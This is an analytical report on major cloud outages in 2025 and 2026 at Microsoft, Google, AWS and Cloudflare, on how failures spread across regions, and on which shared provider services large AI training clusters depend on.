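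As servers crashed, their traffic moved to the remaining ones and overloaded some of them. Microsoft therefore brought servers back gradually to avoid overloading them as they returned. ThousandEyes measured correspondingly uneven failures. Some test connections broke off within about 10 milliseconds, others timed out after several seconds, and one location could fail while a neighbouring one worked. Every application on Front Door was exposed to the fault, but many requests still got through.

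### What failed along with Front Door

Parametrix's *Azure AFD Outage* (2025) recorded disruptions at about 12% of the more than 7,000 online service providers that the company monitors. Notices passed on by Centrilogic list more than a dozen affected Microsoft products, including Azure SQL Database, Azure Virtual Desktop, Container Registry (which stores packaged programs), Microsoft Sentinel (a security service) and Entra ID (Microsoft's identity service). The Stack reported that administrators also had trouble with the Microsoft 365 admin centre.

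The effect on sign-in is less certain. InfoQ, citing a forum post, describes login failures spreading through Entra ID to email, collaboration and gaming. But a later notice limits the Entra ID problem to a policy service for managing devices, identity and access management, and the interface for managing users. These sound more like administrators' tools than the system that checks passwords. The notice also lists Azure Active Directory B2C, which handles sign-in for customers' own apps, so some people probably couldn't log in, but that doesn't show that Entra ID as a whole stopped handling logins.

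The Azure portal is a web page that passes customers' commands to a management interface, which they can also reach from a command line or their own programs. On 9 October, during the portal's second failure, only the web page was affected. Microsoft said in a notice, reproduced in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded* (2025), that customers' resources were unaffected and could still be managed by program.

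On 29 October engineers again moved the portal off Front Door, so that browsers connected to it directly. InfoQ gives the time as 17:26, but a notice Centrilogic posted at 17:07 had already announced the move. Most of the portal then worked, with a few exceptions such as the Marketplace. InfoQ says the move was meant to restore administrators' programmatic access. The 17:07 notice contradicts this, because it recommended the command line and other programmatic tools to anyone who couldn't open the portal. Those tools also need a login, which is another reason to doubt that Entra ID had failed completely.

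At least part of the management interface behind the portal was therefore still usable on 29 October. It is unclear from Microsoft's notices whether all of it was. Microsoft listed Azure SQL Database as affected, for example, but didn't specify whether customers lost access to their databases or only the ability to manage them.

Microsoft deliberately blocked changes to Front Door's own settings, first to stop the fault from spreading and then to add safeguards before allowing changes again. IsDown's *Information* (2025) reproduces a notice that the suspension covered creating, updating and deleting settings, as well as purging stored pages, whether through the portal or from a program. It lasted until 5 November, so customers could not change a routing rule in Front Door for about six days after visitors could reach their websites again.

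During the outage, Microsoft suggested that customers use Azure Traffic Manager, a separate traffic-routing service, to send visitors straight to their own servers. This was practical mainly for customers who had prepared for it. Microsoft's *Networking and connectivity for mission-critical workloads on Azure* calls a failure large enough to threaten Front Door's worldwide availability "hypothetical" and warns that a second global routing service complicates caching, firewall protection and certificate management.

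### Repairs and their deadlines

In December 2025, Tiwari and colleagues published a list of repairs with target dates, and they updated it in March 2026. A third post, which had appeared in Microsoft's *azure front door* collection by early December 2026, reports that every item is complete.

| Repair | Target set in December 2025 | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous processing of settings | Already complete | Complete by December 2025 |
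| Workers that survive a crash of the master process | Already complete | Complete by December 2025 |
| Isolated test process on every edge server | January 2026 | Complete by mid-March 2026 |
| Separate fleet for Microsoft's critical services | March 2026 | First services moved by December 2025; the rest still due in mid-March 2026; later complete |
| Recovery of crashed servers in under ten minutes | March 2026 | Postponed to April 2026; later complete |
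| Shards that separate customers from one another | June 2026 | Complete by early December 2026 |

Microsoft has acknowledged only one delay, the one-month postponement of faster recovery. It isn't established whether the shards were ready in June or whether the separate fleet was ready by the end of March.

Synchronous processing addresses the 29 October failure most directly. An edge server must now finish processing new settings before the rollout can continue, and Microsoft says it can detect a fault in the metadata within ten seconds at each stage. The isolated test process, which Microsoft calls the Food Taster, also loads new settings before the master process does. It handles no user traffic, so a crash there does not affect users. When Microsoft deliberately gave it faulty settings in a January 2026 drill, it crashed as intended and the rollout stopped within about five seconds.

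If bad settings still get through and crash the master process, the worker processes should now keep running on their old settings. To speed up recovery, Microsoft changed the cache so that one customer's faulty file no longer invalidates everyone else's. A restarting server also loads settings only for customers who usually have traffic at that location, and fetches the rest when someone visits those customers' sites. Recovery time therefore depends on the number of customers active at that location rather than the total number signed up.

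The separate fleet lets critical Azure services switch away from the main Front Door automatically. The first services Microsoft moved to it used day-old settings, so a delayed crash would have time to show up in the main fleet before the same settings reached the second one. In February 2026 Microsoft simulated the complete loss of Front Door and reported that these services switched over without affecting traffic. Ordinary customers don't get the second fleet, but Microsoft has published advice for them on designing applications that stay available when global load balancing fails.

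The shards are groups of worker processes. Each edge server randomly assigns each customer to one group, and the assignments differ from server to server, so two customers who share a group on one server are very unlikely to share one on many others. If one customer's settings or traffic crash a group, a routing layer sends the other customers in it to healthy groups elsewhere. Microsoft says it has tested this by deliberately introducing faulty customers, though it hasn't published detailed results. The design as described limits the damage a bad configuration can do once it reaches the edge servers, but customers still share a control plane that could produce one.

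After the October outages, Microsoft slowed rollouts to make them safer, then sped them up again. A customer's change at first took about 45 minutes to reach every site, and by March 2026 it took about 20. According to the third post, rollouts are back to their earlier speed, which was five to ten minutes. Front Door therefore depends heavily on its new automatic tests, because a fault they miss could again reach every edge site before an engineer has time to look at it.

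## What do other outages show about how regions fail together?

In October 2025, AWS customers far from Virginia lost a few functions that relied on services there. Front Door's edge sites failed for a different reason: Microsoft had sent all of them the same bad settings. Other outages at Google and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026 add two more ways for separate regions to fail together, which makes four:

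- Shared service: several regions call on one system and lose something when it fails.
- Copied configuration: each region has its own systems, but one change to their settings or data reaches all of them.
- Common update: each region has its own systems, but the operator gives them the same software, or starts the same update on them, at about the same time.
- Moved load: traffic from a failing place goes to healthy ones, which then fail under the extra work.

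These often combine, but they need different remedies. A provider can replace a shared service with a copy in each region, but this doesn't help if every copy loads the same bad settings. The security risks also differ, because someone who can send settings or software to every region has far more power over those regions than someone who can only send them traffic.

Like AWS's identity and sign-in systems in Virginia, the safety filter in front of Google's Gemini AI models is a shared service. On 27 February 2026, a change to the filter's configuration made it fail on certain requests and lose capacity. Google Cloud (2026) reports that for almost two hours customers got overload errors from all the Gemini models on its Vertex AI platform, both in US regions and at the global address, which isn't tied to one region. Switching to another Gemini model would not have helped, because they all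 depended on the same filter.

### Google's blank policy fields

On 12 June 2025, one faulty record disrupted Google Cloud in every region. Google's report, quoted in part by Willison (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, which checks requests to Google's cloud services against policies and quotas (limits on customer usage). Each region runs its own Service Control, so the regions did not depend on a single shared instance. Each instance reads policies from regional tables in Spanner, Google's distributed database.

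Google had earlier added new code to Service Control and installed it region by region, so that a fault would show up in one region before the code reached the next. But the part with the bug ran only when a particular kind of policy change arrived. None did during the rollout, so the faulty code reached every region without having run.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, an automated update wrote a policy with blank fields into the tables. Google manages quotas worldwide, so Spanner copied the policy to all regions within seconds. When each region's Service Control next checked quotas, it read the policy and ran the faulty code for the first time. The code tried to use a missing value, which caused a null pointer error. It had no instructions for handling that error, so Service Control crashed, restarted and crashed again.

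ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* explains that Google designed Spanner to replicate data between data centres in real time. That speed is normally an advantage, but in this case it left no time to notice that one region was failing before the others had the same record. Front Door's settings, by contrast, passed through a series of stages on their way to the edge, though the checks at those stages missed the fault.

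Google emphasises the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets it turn on new code gradually by region and project, starting with internal projects. A flag would have exposed the bug in staging, according to the part of Google's report reproduced by Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer. This is plausible, but a flag only delays the point at which new code is active everywhere, after which a bad record could still reach every region in seconds. BTW Media's *One policy every region* therefore treats the bug as narrow and the larger failure as architectural.

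Engineers recovered by bypassing the faulty quota check, and most regions were back within two hours. The region in Iowa (us-central1) took longer because copies of Service Control overloaded its database as they restarted. Sources differ on how long the outage lasted. BTW Media gives 10:51 to 18:18, almost seven and a half hours. *Google Cloud Service Health Updates*, on thenote.app, summarizes Google's first, short report and gives 10:49 to 13:49, with leftover problems in some products for up to an hour and in a few for longer.

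More than 50 services returned errors, including Google's web console. But servers and data streams that customers had already set up mostly kept working, according to BTW Media. Customers lost the ability to inspect, change, enlarge or repair them. Static stability should produce this pattern, but it helped little when customers' applications had to make a fresh request to a Google service each time somebody used them.

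Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 was similar. According to the company, a file that its servers use to recognise bots grew past a size limit. Cloudflare automatically distributed the file across its network, and the software that read it crashed.

### Azure updates that resumed together

On the evening of 30 September 2026, network gateways in 33 Azure regions had problems. Each region has its own control plane for these gateways, and the control planes became overloaded separately because Microsoft had given them too much work at about the same time. No faulty record had spread between the regions, and no central system had failed.

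The gateways connect customers' private networks in Azure to other networks. Microsoft normally updates their operating systems in stages, checking the results of each stage before starting the next. A temporary restriction had paused these updates for a group of gateways, and when it expired, many updates resumed within a short period. Gateways restart during an update and then fetch their configuration from the regional control plane. Microsoft had also deployed a change that slowed the control plane's handling of these requests. It attributes the overload to the combination of more requests and slower processing.

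For most affected customers, this meant that attempts to create or change gateways, firewalls and similar services sometimes failed. Some users of ExpressRoute, which links a company's premises to Azure over a private connection, lost that connection. An ExpressRoute gateway has redundant instances so that one can carry traffic while another restarts. But the update system marked the first instance as healthy before it had recovered its routes, then restarted the second, which left neither able to direct traffic to the company's premises.

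These gateways recovered by themselves from their stored configurations. Microsoft puts the recovery at 22:36 UTC, more than two and a half hours before engineers began the repair that ended the wider outage.

Engineers took a while to find that repair. They paused further updates at 21:45, but the control planes stayed overloaded. Moving control plane traffic elsewhere helped only briefly, and problems in other platform services hindered attempts to add capacity. At 23:55 engineers identified the change that had slowed the control plane. They began undoing it at 01:15, starting with one region, and finished at 02:15, five hours and 45 minutes after the outage started.

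The affected regions included North Europe (in Ireland) and West Europe (in the Netherlands), which Microsoft pairs for disaster recovery. A company that used one to back up the other could have had trouble in both that night, though perhaps not at the same time, because the times varied by region. Two regions with separate buildings, power and control planes are less independent than they look if their provider updates them on the same schedule. Microsoft planned to make paused updates resume in stages by the end of October 2026 and to better protect the control plane against overload by June 2027.

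### How rerouting spread the Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, organisations around the world lost email for most of a day. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, receives connections from Outlook and phones through gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a latent defect in Windows on these servers. The defect was specific to a configuration that Exchange Online uses and was not in standard installations of Windows.

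Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July update for the gateways. It caused lock contention, in which tasks that need the same lock have to wait for one another. On a busy server, the backlog used up the processor and memory. The problem is worse on machines with more processor cores, because more tasks compete for the lock at once. But *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the load tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores. The update passed them and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

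Microsoft lists three conditions that together triggered the defect:

- Planned maintenance had reduced the capacity of the gateways.
- Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved its traffic onto Exchange Online's gateways.
- North American traffic was at its peak.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was missing, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more load than usual, even before Teams started using the gateway about 15 hours ahead of the outage. Microsoft considers this combination of missing capacity and added traffic normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

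The defect caused some servers to stop responding. An automatic system sent their traffic to servers that were still working, but these had the same defect and now had more work, so they stopped responding too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) traces the spread from outside Microsoft, using data from many broadband providers. The data combine network traffic records with the names that users' devices looked up, so Exchange traffic can be distinguished from that of other Microsoft services. Traffic first dropped in Santiago and Chicago, at about 17:33 UTC. Over the next eight minutes it also collapsed across most of Canada and the United States. The failure had reached India, Brazil and London by 17:52, and it reached Singapore soon after. An hour into the outage, Exchange traffic was down 84% worldwide.

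At that point it was almost 2 a.m. in Singapore and after 11 p.m. in India. Local users can hardly have overloaded the servers at that hour, which is good evidence that the load came from elsewhere. Microsoft divides its network into sections that should keep a failure within one region, but Charles Lamanna, the executive who explained the outage publicly, acknowledged that they had not contained this one.

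A common update also contributed to the outage. Every gateway had received the defective July code, so there was nowhere safe to send the traffic. But the servers had run that code since the summer, so the defect alone doesn't explain when they failed. They failed within minutes of one another because rerouting moved the overload from place to place.

Teams, SharePoint, OneDrive and the Office apps had another gateway and, according to Lamanna, switched to it, but Exchange Online had no alternative. Infoblox found that traffic to Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive followed its normal daily pattern throughout the outage. Microsoft still lists all three among the affected services, perhaps because some of their features depend on Exchange.

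Recovery was slow partly because Outlook and phones kept trying to reconnect. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the expected level, while responses fell to about 73% below it. Each server that came back was immediately overwhelmed again. Researchers call this a metastable failure, in which the load from waiting clients keeps a system down after the original fault is gone. The queue of lease renewals at AWS in October 2025 had a similar effect.

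The other reason was that the faulty code was several months old, so engineers couldn't simply undo a recent change and had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour of Windows. According to Noureen (2026), in *Microsoft Explains Causes of Microsoft 365 Outage*, they took groups of servers offline, installed the update, restarted the servers and gradually returned them to use. Lamanna says they sometimes updated more than half of a region at once. This was much bolder than a normal staged rollout because it exposed many servers to the new code at the same time, but by then most of those servers weren't working anyway.

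The outage officially lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* gives the times from the final report as 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, while Infoblox counts almost 18 hours, from 17:35 to about 11:20. The end times differ partly because service came back in waves. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives a first-hand account of email starting to arrive at around 10:00. The difference in start times is harder to explain, but some users may have had trouble for over an hour before the servers collapsed.

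### Failures that stayed local

Some large failures stay within one region. On 20 October 2026, part of Google's London region lost power. One of the two main supply lines to a data centre was out of use for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other. Diesel generators should have started, but their controller measured the voltage on the supply side of the disconnected line, which was still live, so it never sent the start signal. A standby controller used the same logic and sensors, so it offered no protection against this mistake, just as the three DNS Enactors at AWS offered none against a mistake they shared.

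The batteries ran out within minutes, and an entire availability zone went down at 07:00 local time. Power returned to the data halls at 08:20, but most customers' workloads weren't back until 13:08 because many storage devices needed recovery after the sudden power loss. Google Cloud found no effects outside the London region, even though some workloads moved to other regions.

Inside the region, the failure did cross the boundaries between zones. Google gives two main causes, which are small-scale versions of moved load and a shared service. Workloads from the dead zone rushed to the other two zones and used up their spare capacity. And regional control planes went on calling components in the dead zone, which delayed new work while those calls timed out. Customers who had paid for protection against the loss of a zone didn't always get it:

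- AlloyDB, a database service, took up to 95 minutes to start switching some customers to another zone.
- Apigee X, which manages access to customers' programs, keeps three copies of its data in three zones. A scheduling mistake had put two of the three in the zone that lost power, so some clusters failed for more than seven hours.
- Looker, a data analysis service, depended on other Google services that were themselves struggling. About 45% of its instances stopped responding.

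Other services handled the outage as designed. Bigtable, another database, switched to healthy copies for customers who had set them up. Dataflow, which processes large amounts of data, sent new batch jobs to other zones within about a minute.

A smaller power failure hit one of Google's zones in the Netherlands in July 2026. Google Cloud (2026) traces it to a three-millisecond voltage drop, after which a protective breaker tripped and the cooling failed. Three specialised services were down for almost 15 hours.

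In June 2026, a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced an emergency shutdown of Google's networking equipment there. Google rerouted the traffic, which then exceeded capacity in several Indian cities. Customers had slow connections and may have lost data packets until 26 June, but Google Cloud reports no chain of failing sites like the one at Microsoft. Moving load to other sites can therefore cause congestion without making those sites fail, at least where the equipment receiving the load has no defect that overload can trigger.

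Regions contain power cuts and fires well because they are far apart and have separate supplies. Software failures are harder to contain, but regions sometimes do contain them. Most of the AWS failure of October 2025 stayed in Virginia, and a failure of Azure's AI services on 29 September 2026 stayed in Sweden. Messageware's *Microsoft 365 down* describes a maintenance failure at Microsoft, probably the one in Azure's West US region in July 2026, in which a bug elsewhere in the automation corrupted the input to a safety check. Microsoft afterwards advised running critical workloads in several regions, which helps only if the other regions keep working.

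The London power cut showed that Google's other regions could manage without one London zone. But a contained power cut is little evidence of how those regions would handle a software fault such as a bad policy record. They had failed to cope with one in June 2025.

### Comparing the outages

The durations below come from the providers, except for the longer figure for Google's June 2025 outage, which is from BTW Media.

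| Outage | Shared component | Reach | Duration | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, 20 October 2025 | Identity, sign-in and support systems | A few functions outside Virginia | Under 3 hours outside Virginia | Running servers; permission checks in other regions |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Settings copied to every edge site | Worldwide | 8 h 24 min | Many individual requests |
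| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Policy data copied to every region | Worldwide | 3 hours for the main part; about 7.5 hours in all | Most existing servers and data streams |
| Azure gateways, 30 September 2026 | Update schedule and control plane software | 33 regions | 5 h 45 min | Connections through most gateways |
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November 2026 | Gateway software, and rerouting between regions | Worldwide | 23 h 50 min | Most use of Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive |
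| Google London, 20 October 2026 | Power supply of one zone | One region | 6 h 8 min | Other regions; the other two zones, with errors and delays |
| Google Netherlands, July 2026 | Power and cooling of one zone | One zone | 14 h 55 min | All but three services, as far as Google reports |

Outages that spread more widely don't necessarily last longer. The failure in the Netherlands lasted much longer than the main part of Google's worldwide outage, because engineers can bypass a faulty software check more quickly than they can restore cooling and damaged storage. In the longest outage, waiting users kept the system down.

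In most of these cases, existing resources fared better than attempts to create or change something. Microsoft 365 is the clearest exception. Exchange Online's mailboxes were presumably intact throughout, but every user had to reach them through the gateways, which are part of the data plane. Customers would therefore have been no better off if they had stopped making changes beforehand.

### What published reports leave out

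The table doesn't show how often regions fail together. Providers choose which failures to write about, and AWS is not the only one that chooses large ones. Google Cloud's public dashboard leaves out some problems that affect too few people, and its help pages direct customers to the support centre for the most comprehensive list. A fault that spreads to 33 regions is therefore much more likely to produce a public report than one that disrupts a single service in one region for ten minutes. Published reports probably exaggerate the share of failures that spread. Correcting for this would require the number of failures that stayed local, which none of these reports gives.

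The providers also write the accounts themselves, and they sometimes change them. Microsoft's preliminary report on the November 2026 outage attributed the missing 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before, according to Constantin, while the final report refers to planned maintenance. The preliminary report went to customers through their administration pages, and the public got an abridged version on social media. Outsiders can confirm from the traffic data that Exchange Online failed worldwide and in sequence, but not that a lock in Windows caused the failure.

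Even the reach of a failure can be unclear. On 20 August 2026, many Google services, including its identity service, had problems in the Oregon region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the outage lasted from 08:00 to 10:22 Pacific time, but the heading of the same status page gives 08:40 to 12:20 and lists "Global" beside Oregon as an affected location. That label could mean customers elsewhere had errors, or only that one of the affected products has no region of its own. Google also used the label for the Delhi fire, although the delays it described were in India.

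The most serious gap is that a shared dependence appears in these reports only after it fails. Microsoft's gateways shared a defect for more than three months before anyone outside the company could have known, and the faulty code in Google's Service Control was in every region before it first ran. Two regions that have never failed together may still share a system that has never broken, so a list of shared systems drawn from past outages is a minimum. Google's two misplaced copies of Apigee data did no visible harm until the zone that held them lost power. Google then checked the rest of its Apigee systems for uneven placement and added monitoring to detect it.

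## Which shared services does a dedicated AI cluster depend on?

Cloud providers don't publish lists of the systems that a large AI cluster shares with their other customers, but a partial list can be pieced together from their announcements about the clusters and the manuals for the services the clusters run on. The outages of 2025 and 2026 also give some idea of which shared systems matter to AI companies in practice.

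### What "dedicated" covers

A provider can set aside a group of servers for a customer, give those servers their own network, or build a whole site for AI. A customer with all three may still use the provider's ordinary systems to log in, start machines and store files.

Project Rainier, the AWS cluster that Anthropic uses for Claude, spans several data centres in the United States. It opened with nearly half a million of AWS's own Trainium2 chips. Each server has 16 chips, and fast direct links join four servers into a 64-chip unit. Another network connects these units within and between buildings. But Amazon describes Rainier as an "EC2 UltraCluster", so its machines belong to EC2, the same rental service whose launches failed in Virginia in October 2025. Amazon also presents AWS's control of everything from the chips to the software that runs on them as an advantage. It names Anthropic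 as a user but doesn't say whether Anthropic has the cluster to itself.

By April 2026, Anthropic was training and serving Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips. It had also agreed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years, for up to five gigawatts of capacity. The agreement covers AWS's general-purpose Graviton processors as well as its AI chips, so Anthropic evidently rents ordinary cloud computing too.

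Fairwater is Microsoft's design for sites built for AI. Microsoft (2026) reports that the first, in Wisconsin, was fully operational by June 2026. A second is near Atlanta. Each site is a single cluster that connects every GPU (the type of chip that does most AI computing) to every other. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), a dedicated long-distance network joins the sites to one another and to older AI supercomputers.

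That network is dedicated to AI, but several users share it. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* lists OpenAI, Microsoft's Superintelligence Team and its Copilot assistants. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, put the site's computing power in July 2026 at the equivalent of 446,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with OpenAI and Microsoft as the likely users. Microsoft also advertises that it can move capacity between kinds of work. OpenAI may have part of Fairwater reserved, but some system presumably has to allocate chips across all the users.

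The Atlanta site also depends heavily on the electricity grid, though only for availability. Microsoft chose a location with reliable power and left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the GPUs. It says the site can have power 99.99% of the time, which would allow about 53 minutes a year without power.

Google rents out clusters of GPUs and of its own AI chips, called TPUs. Customers can manage large clusters with Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines (called nodes) and restarts programs that fail. In a managed Kubernetes service, the provider runs the control plane. Google Cloud announced support for 65,000 nodes in one cluster, and Google argues for using as few clusters as possible so that customers can shift capacity between training, research and serving. One cluster can run five jobs that each match Google's earlier record for the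 largest training job, but all five then depend on the same control plane.

Google's outage of June 2025 suggests that dedicated clusters also depend on a shared service for checking requests. The failure was in Service Control, which checks requests across Google Cloud, so customers probably couldn't start or change TPU machines during the outage.

An outage in a distant region can affect Outposts racks in customers' own buildings. AWS says its October 2025 outage disrupted "Outposts lifecycle operations", among other things.

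### The services behind a training run

The table lists the shared services in the order a training run uses them, from login to logs. "Documented" means a public source describes the dependence for these clusters. "Inferred" means the provider's ordinary services work this way and the cluster probably does too. "Unknown" means too little information is public to tell.

| Step | Shared service | Claude training on AWS | Microsoft's Fairwater sites |
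|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | Identity service | Inferred (IAM) | Inferred (Entra ID) |
| Starting servers | Compute control plane | Documented (EC2) | Inferred (Azure) |
| Assigning jobs to servers | Cluster manager | Documented (EKS) | Unknown |
| Fetching temporary credentials | Identity service | Inferred (IAM) | Inferred (Entra ID) |
| Fetching decryption keys | Key management service | Unknown | Unknown |
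| Resolving names | DNS | Inferred | Inferred |
| Reading data and saving progress | Storage service | Inferred (S3 or similar) | Documented (Azure storage) |
| Replacing failed machines | Compute control plane | Inferred (EC2) | Inferred (Azure) |
| Sending logs | Monitoring service | Unknown | Unknown |

Even the documented entries don't show whether AWS runs a separate copy of a control plane for its largest customers or puts them on the one everyone else uses. Amazon names St. Joseph County, Indiana, as one of Rainier's sites but doesn't name the AWS region that manages the machines there. If that region isn't Virginia, the failed server launches of October 2025 would not have affected the site, although IAM's control plane would still be in Virginia.

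The best-documented service is EKS, AWS's managed Kubernetes. AWS says Anthropic is one of the developers that adopted it for very large clusters. A cluster can have up to 100,000 nodes, and *Under the hood* (Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi) says that is enough for 1.6 million Trainium chips. So one cluster could in principle hold all the Trainium2 chips Anthropic was using in April 2026, if there were not many more than a million.

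Kubernetes keeps a database of the cluster's machines and the programs assigned to them. For the largest EKS clusters, AWS has moved part of this database's work to a transaction journal spread over several availability zones, according to Kazuya's summary of another AWS talk. In the same talk, Anthropic's Nova DasSarma explained how the company trains Claude on these clusters with its own scheduling software. So Anthropic decides where each job runs, but AWS keeps part of the record. AWS also sells reserved capacity for the EKS control plane. This should help if other customers' demand is the problem, but AWS still operates the control plane. During the October 2025 outage, EKS customers in Virginia had trouble launching containers and enlarging their clusters.

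The closest public guide to the other steps is the documentation for SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's ready-made system for training clusters. Anthropic may not use it, but any large cluster must do similar work. Alchemy's *HyperPod*, a software vendor's documentation, explains that each new server runs a start-up script stored in S3. The script typically installs the scheduler, connects the file system and sets up monitoring. If S3 were down, a working EC2 control plane would therefore not be enough to add a machine. The machine probably also needs DNS to find S3 and credentials to read from it.

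Temporary credentials are a possible weak point in a long training run because they expire and must be renewed. In October 2025, some of AWS's Redshift clusters became unavailable after their machines couldn't renew their credentials. A training cluster that relies on temporary credentials could start normally, run for hours and then lose access to its storage. Whether the run would stop depends on how long the credentials last and how the software handles a failed renewal, and neither is public for the largest clusters.

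Storage holds the training data and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model that let a run resume after a failure. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft's Global AI Infrastructure* reports that Fairwater relies on a redesigned version of Azure's storage system, which pools hundreds of thousands of drives. If storage failed, a run could perhaps continue for a while on data it had already loaded, but it couldn't save its progress. Checkpoints are also sensitive because they contain the model's weights.

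A run can probably continue longer without logs than without storage. But if the monitoring service fails, engineers may not notice that a machine is producing errors or slowing down the rest.

Between these steps, the chips mostly exchange data with one another over the cluster's own network, so a run in progress may need little from the provider's control planes until credentials expire or a machine breaks. The cluster also depends on the provider's shared systems for managing firmware and hardware, and on the shared software that runs its network switches. Fairwater's switches, for example, run Microsoft's own operating system, SONiC.

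### What outages did to AI companies

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 affected OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* in the trade magazine CRN (Haranas, 2026). The article doesn't explain how the outage affected them.

The companies' notices support the claim, but they describe a much smaller problem than it suggests. Anthropic's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) dates from 17:52 UTC on 12 November, 19 minutes after Infoblox first saw Exchange traffic drop. The connector gives Claude access to a user's Microsoft mail, SharePoint files, Teams chats and calendar. Requests through it could fail, and users might not be able to set up new connections. OpenAI's *Elevated errors affecting the Microsoft 365 connector* (2026) reported a similar problem in ChatGPT the same day and listed only "Connectors/Apps" as affected. *Microsoft's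 Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026) also traces the effect on both chatbots to their connectors.

People would have had trouble getting Claude to summarise the morning's email, but probably wouldn't have noticed a problem when asking it to explain a poem. The notices list no problem with the models or with training. Staff at either company may have lost their email if they used Exchange Online, but that would have been an ordinary office problem.

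Reports of an earlier Exchange Online outage, in September 2026, are harder to interpret. The Express Tribune's *Major AI platforms suffer outages* describes disruptions at Claude, ChatGPT and Grok (xAI's chatbot) at the same time. But Anthropic's status page listed problems with particular Claude models, and it isn't obvious how an email failure would cause those. The failures could also have coincided without a common cause, since AI companies have outages of their own. Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that rapid growth in consumer use had made Claude less reliable, especially at peak hours, and Haranas lists several Claude outages in August as a separate item.

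Public chatbots sometimes fail because someone else's system fails. The AWS outage of October 2025 affected ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *Azure outage takes multiple Microsoft services, customer websites offline* (2025), although the article doesn't specify which part of ChatGPT relied on AWS. On 5 June 2026, some people couldn't log in to ChatGPT with their personal Microsoft accounts. OpenAI's *Users unable to sign in using Microsoft personal accounts* (2026) shows that the problem lasted a little over an hour, from the first notice to full recovery, but gives no cause. A login failure like this can make a chatbot unavailable to some users while its models are working normally.

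None of these cases is evidence that a training cluster stopped. For example, ChatGPT's website could depend partly on AWS while OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's hardware.

### The Azure OpenAI failure in Sweden

A much closer dependence failed on 29 September 2026. For almost six hours, from 10:03 to 15:58 UTC, customers using Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, in the Sweden Central region got intermittent errors and slow answers. Requests failed because the service couldn't look up information about the accounts that had sent them. Microsoft reports no fault in the models or the GPUs.

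A shared backend service in the region supplies each account's metadata and settings. It reads them from a cache (a fast temporary store) or from a database. Other internal services need the same information, so they keep caches of their own and normally contact the backend only when something is missing. The failure developed as follows:

1. At 09:38 Microsoft began a planned update of one of these internal services. The update cleared the service's caches during the region's peak hours.
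2. Two defects in how the service read its caches made the problem worse. Most lookups bypassed the caches and went straight to the backend.
3. By about 10:00 the backend was getting roughly 20 times its normal traffic.
4. The backend's own cache reached its limit and slowed down. Connections stayed open longer, and clients retried their failed requests. The machines that ran the backend used up their network connections and couldn't open new ones to the cache or the database.
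5. An automatic health check tested whether each instance of the backend could connect to the database. Instances that couldn't were restarted, which left fewer to handle the load, and the retries then overloaded those too.

The surge started the outage, but Microsoft mainly blames the health check for how long the outage lasted. Engineers found the connection timeouts at 11:30 and confirmed at 13:55 that the database was healthy. They tried changing the number of instances and adding processing power and memory, but this had little effect. At 15:40 they changed the health check so that it no longer needed a remote connection. The restarts stopped, and the service recovered 18 minutes later. Engineers didn't trace the extra traffic to the morning's update until 16:30, after the outage was over.

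AWS's load balancers had a similar problem in October 2025, when health checks removed working equipment from service. In both cases, the check tested whether something else was reachable and used the result to determine whether the machine itself was healthy.

Some Azure OpenAI customers could avoid the failure because Microsoft offers deployments that can send requests to several regions, either worldwide or within a geographic boundary. It also offers single-region deployments, and a customer who had chosen one in Sweden Central, perhaps to keep processing in one country, presumably had to wait or switch regions manually.

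Microsoft planned to limit sudden surges and enlarge the cache by the end of October 2026, and to divide the cache into parts by the end of December.

A developer that trains on reserved servers wouldn't need this lookup, but one that serves a finished model might. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude directly and through the model services of AWS, Google and Microsoft. Those services have to identify the customer behind each request, so they probably depend on some shared account system, even if the chips that run the model are reserved.

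### Fourteen hours without new servers

There is no comparable public account of a cloud outage stopping a large training run. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because AI developers have little reason to announce a lost day of training. But we can estimate the likely effect of one dependence, the need to replace broken machines.

Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 GPUs and reportedly had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At that rate, the cluster would average 4.5 interruptions if it couldn't launch new servers for 14 hours, roughly the length of the EC2 trouble in October 2025. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with the same failure rate per GPU would average about 28.

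The table assumes that:

- every interruption disables one server with eight GPUs, and the server needs replacing;
- failures are independent of one another and equally likely at any time;
- the run needs all its servers and stops if one is missing;
- no replacement is available from the provider for the full 14 hours;
- restarting from a checkpoint takes no time.

| | 16,384 GPUs | 100,000 GPUs |
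|---|---|---|
| Average time between failures | 3 h 6 min | 30 min |
| Average number of failures in 14 hours | 4.5 | 28 |
| Average time lost without spare servers | 10.9 h | 13.5 h |
| Spare servers for a 99% chance of getting through | 10 | About 40 |
| Spares as a share of all servers | 0.5% | 0.3% |

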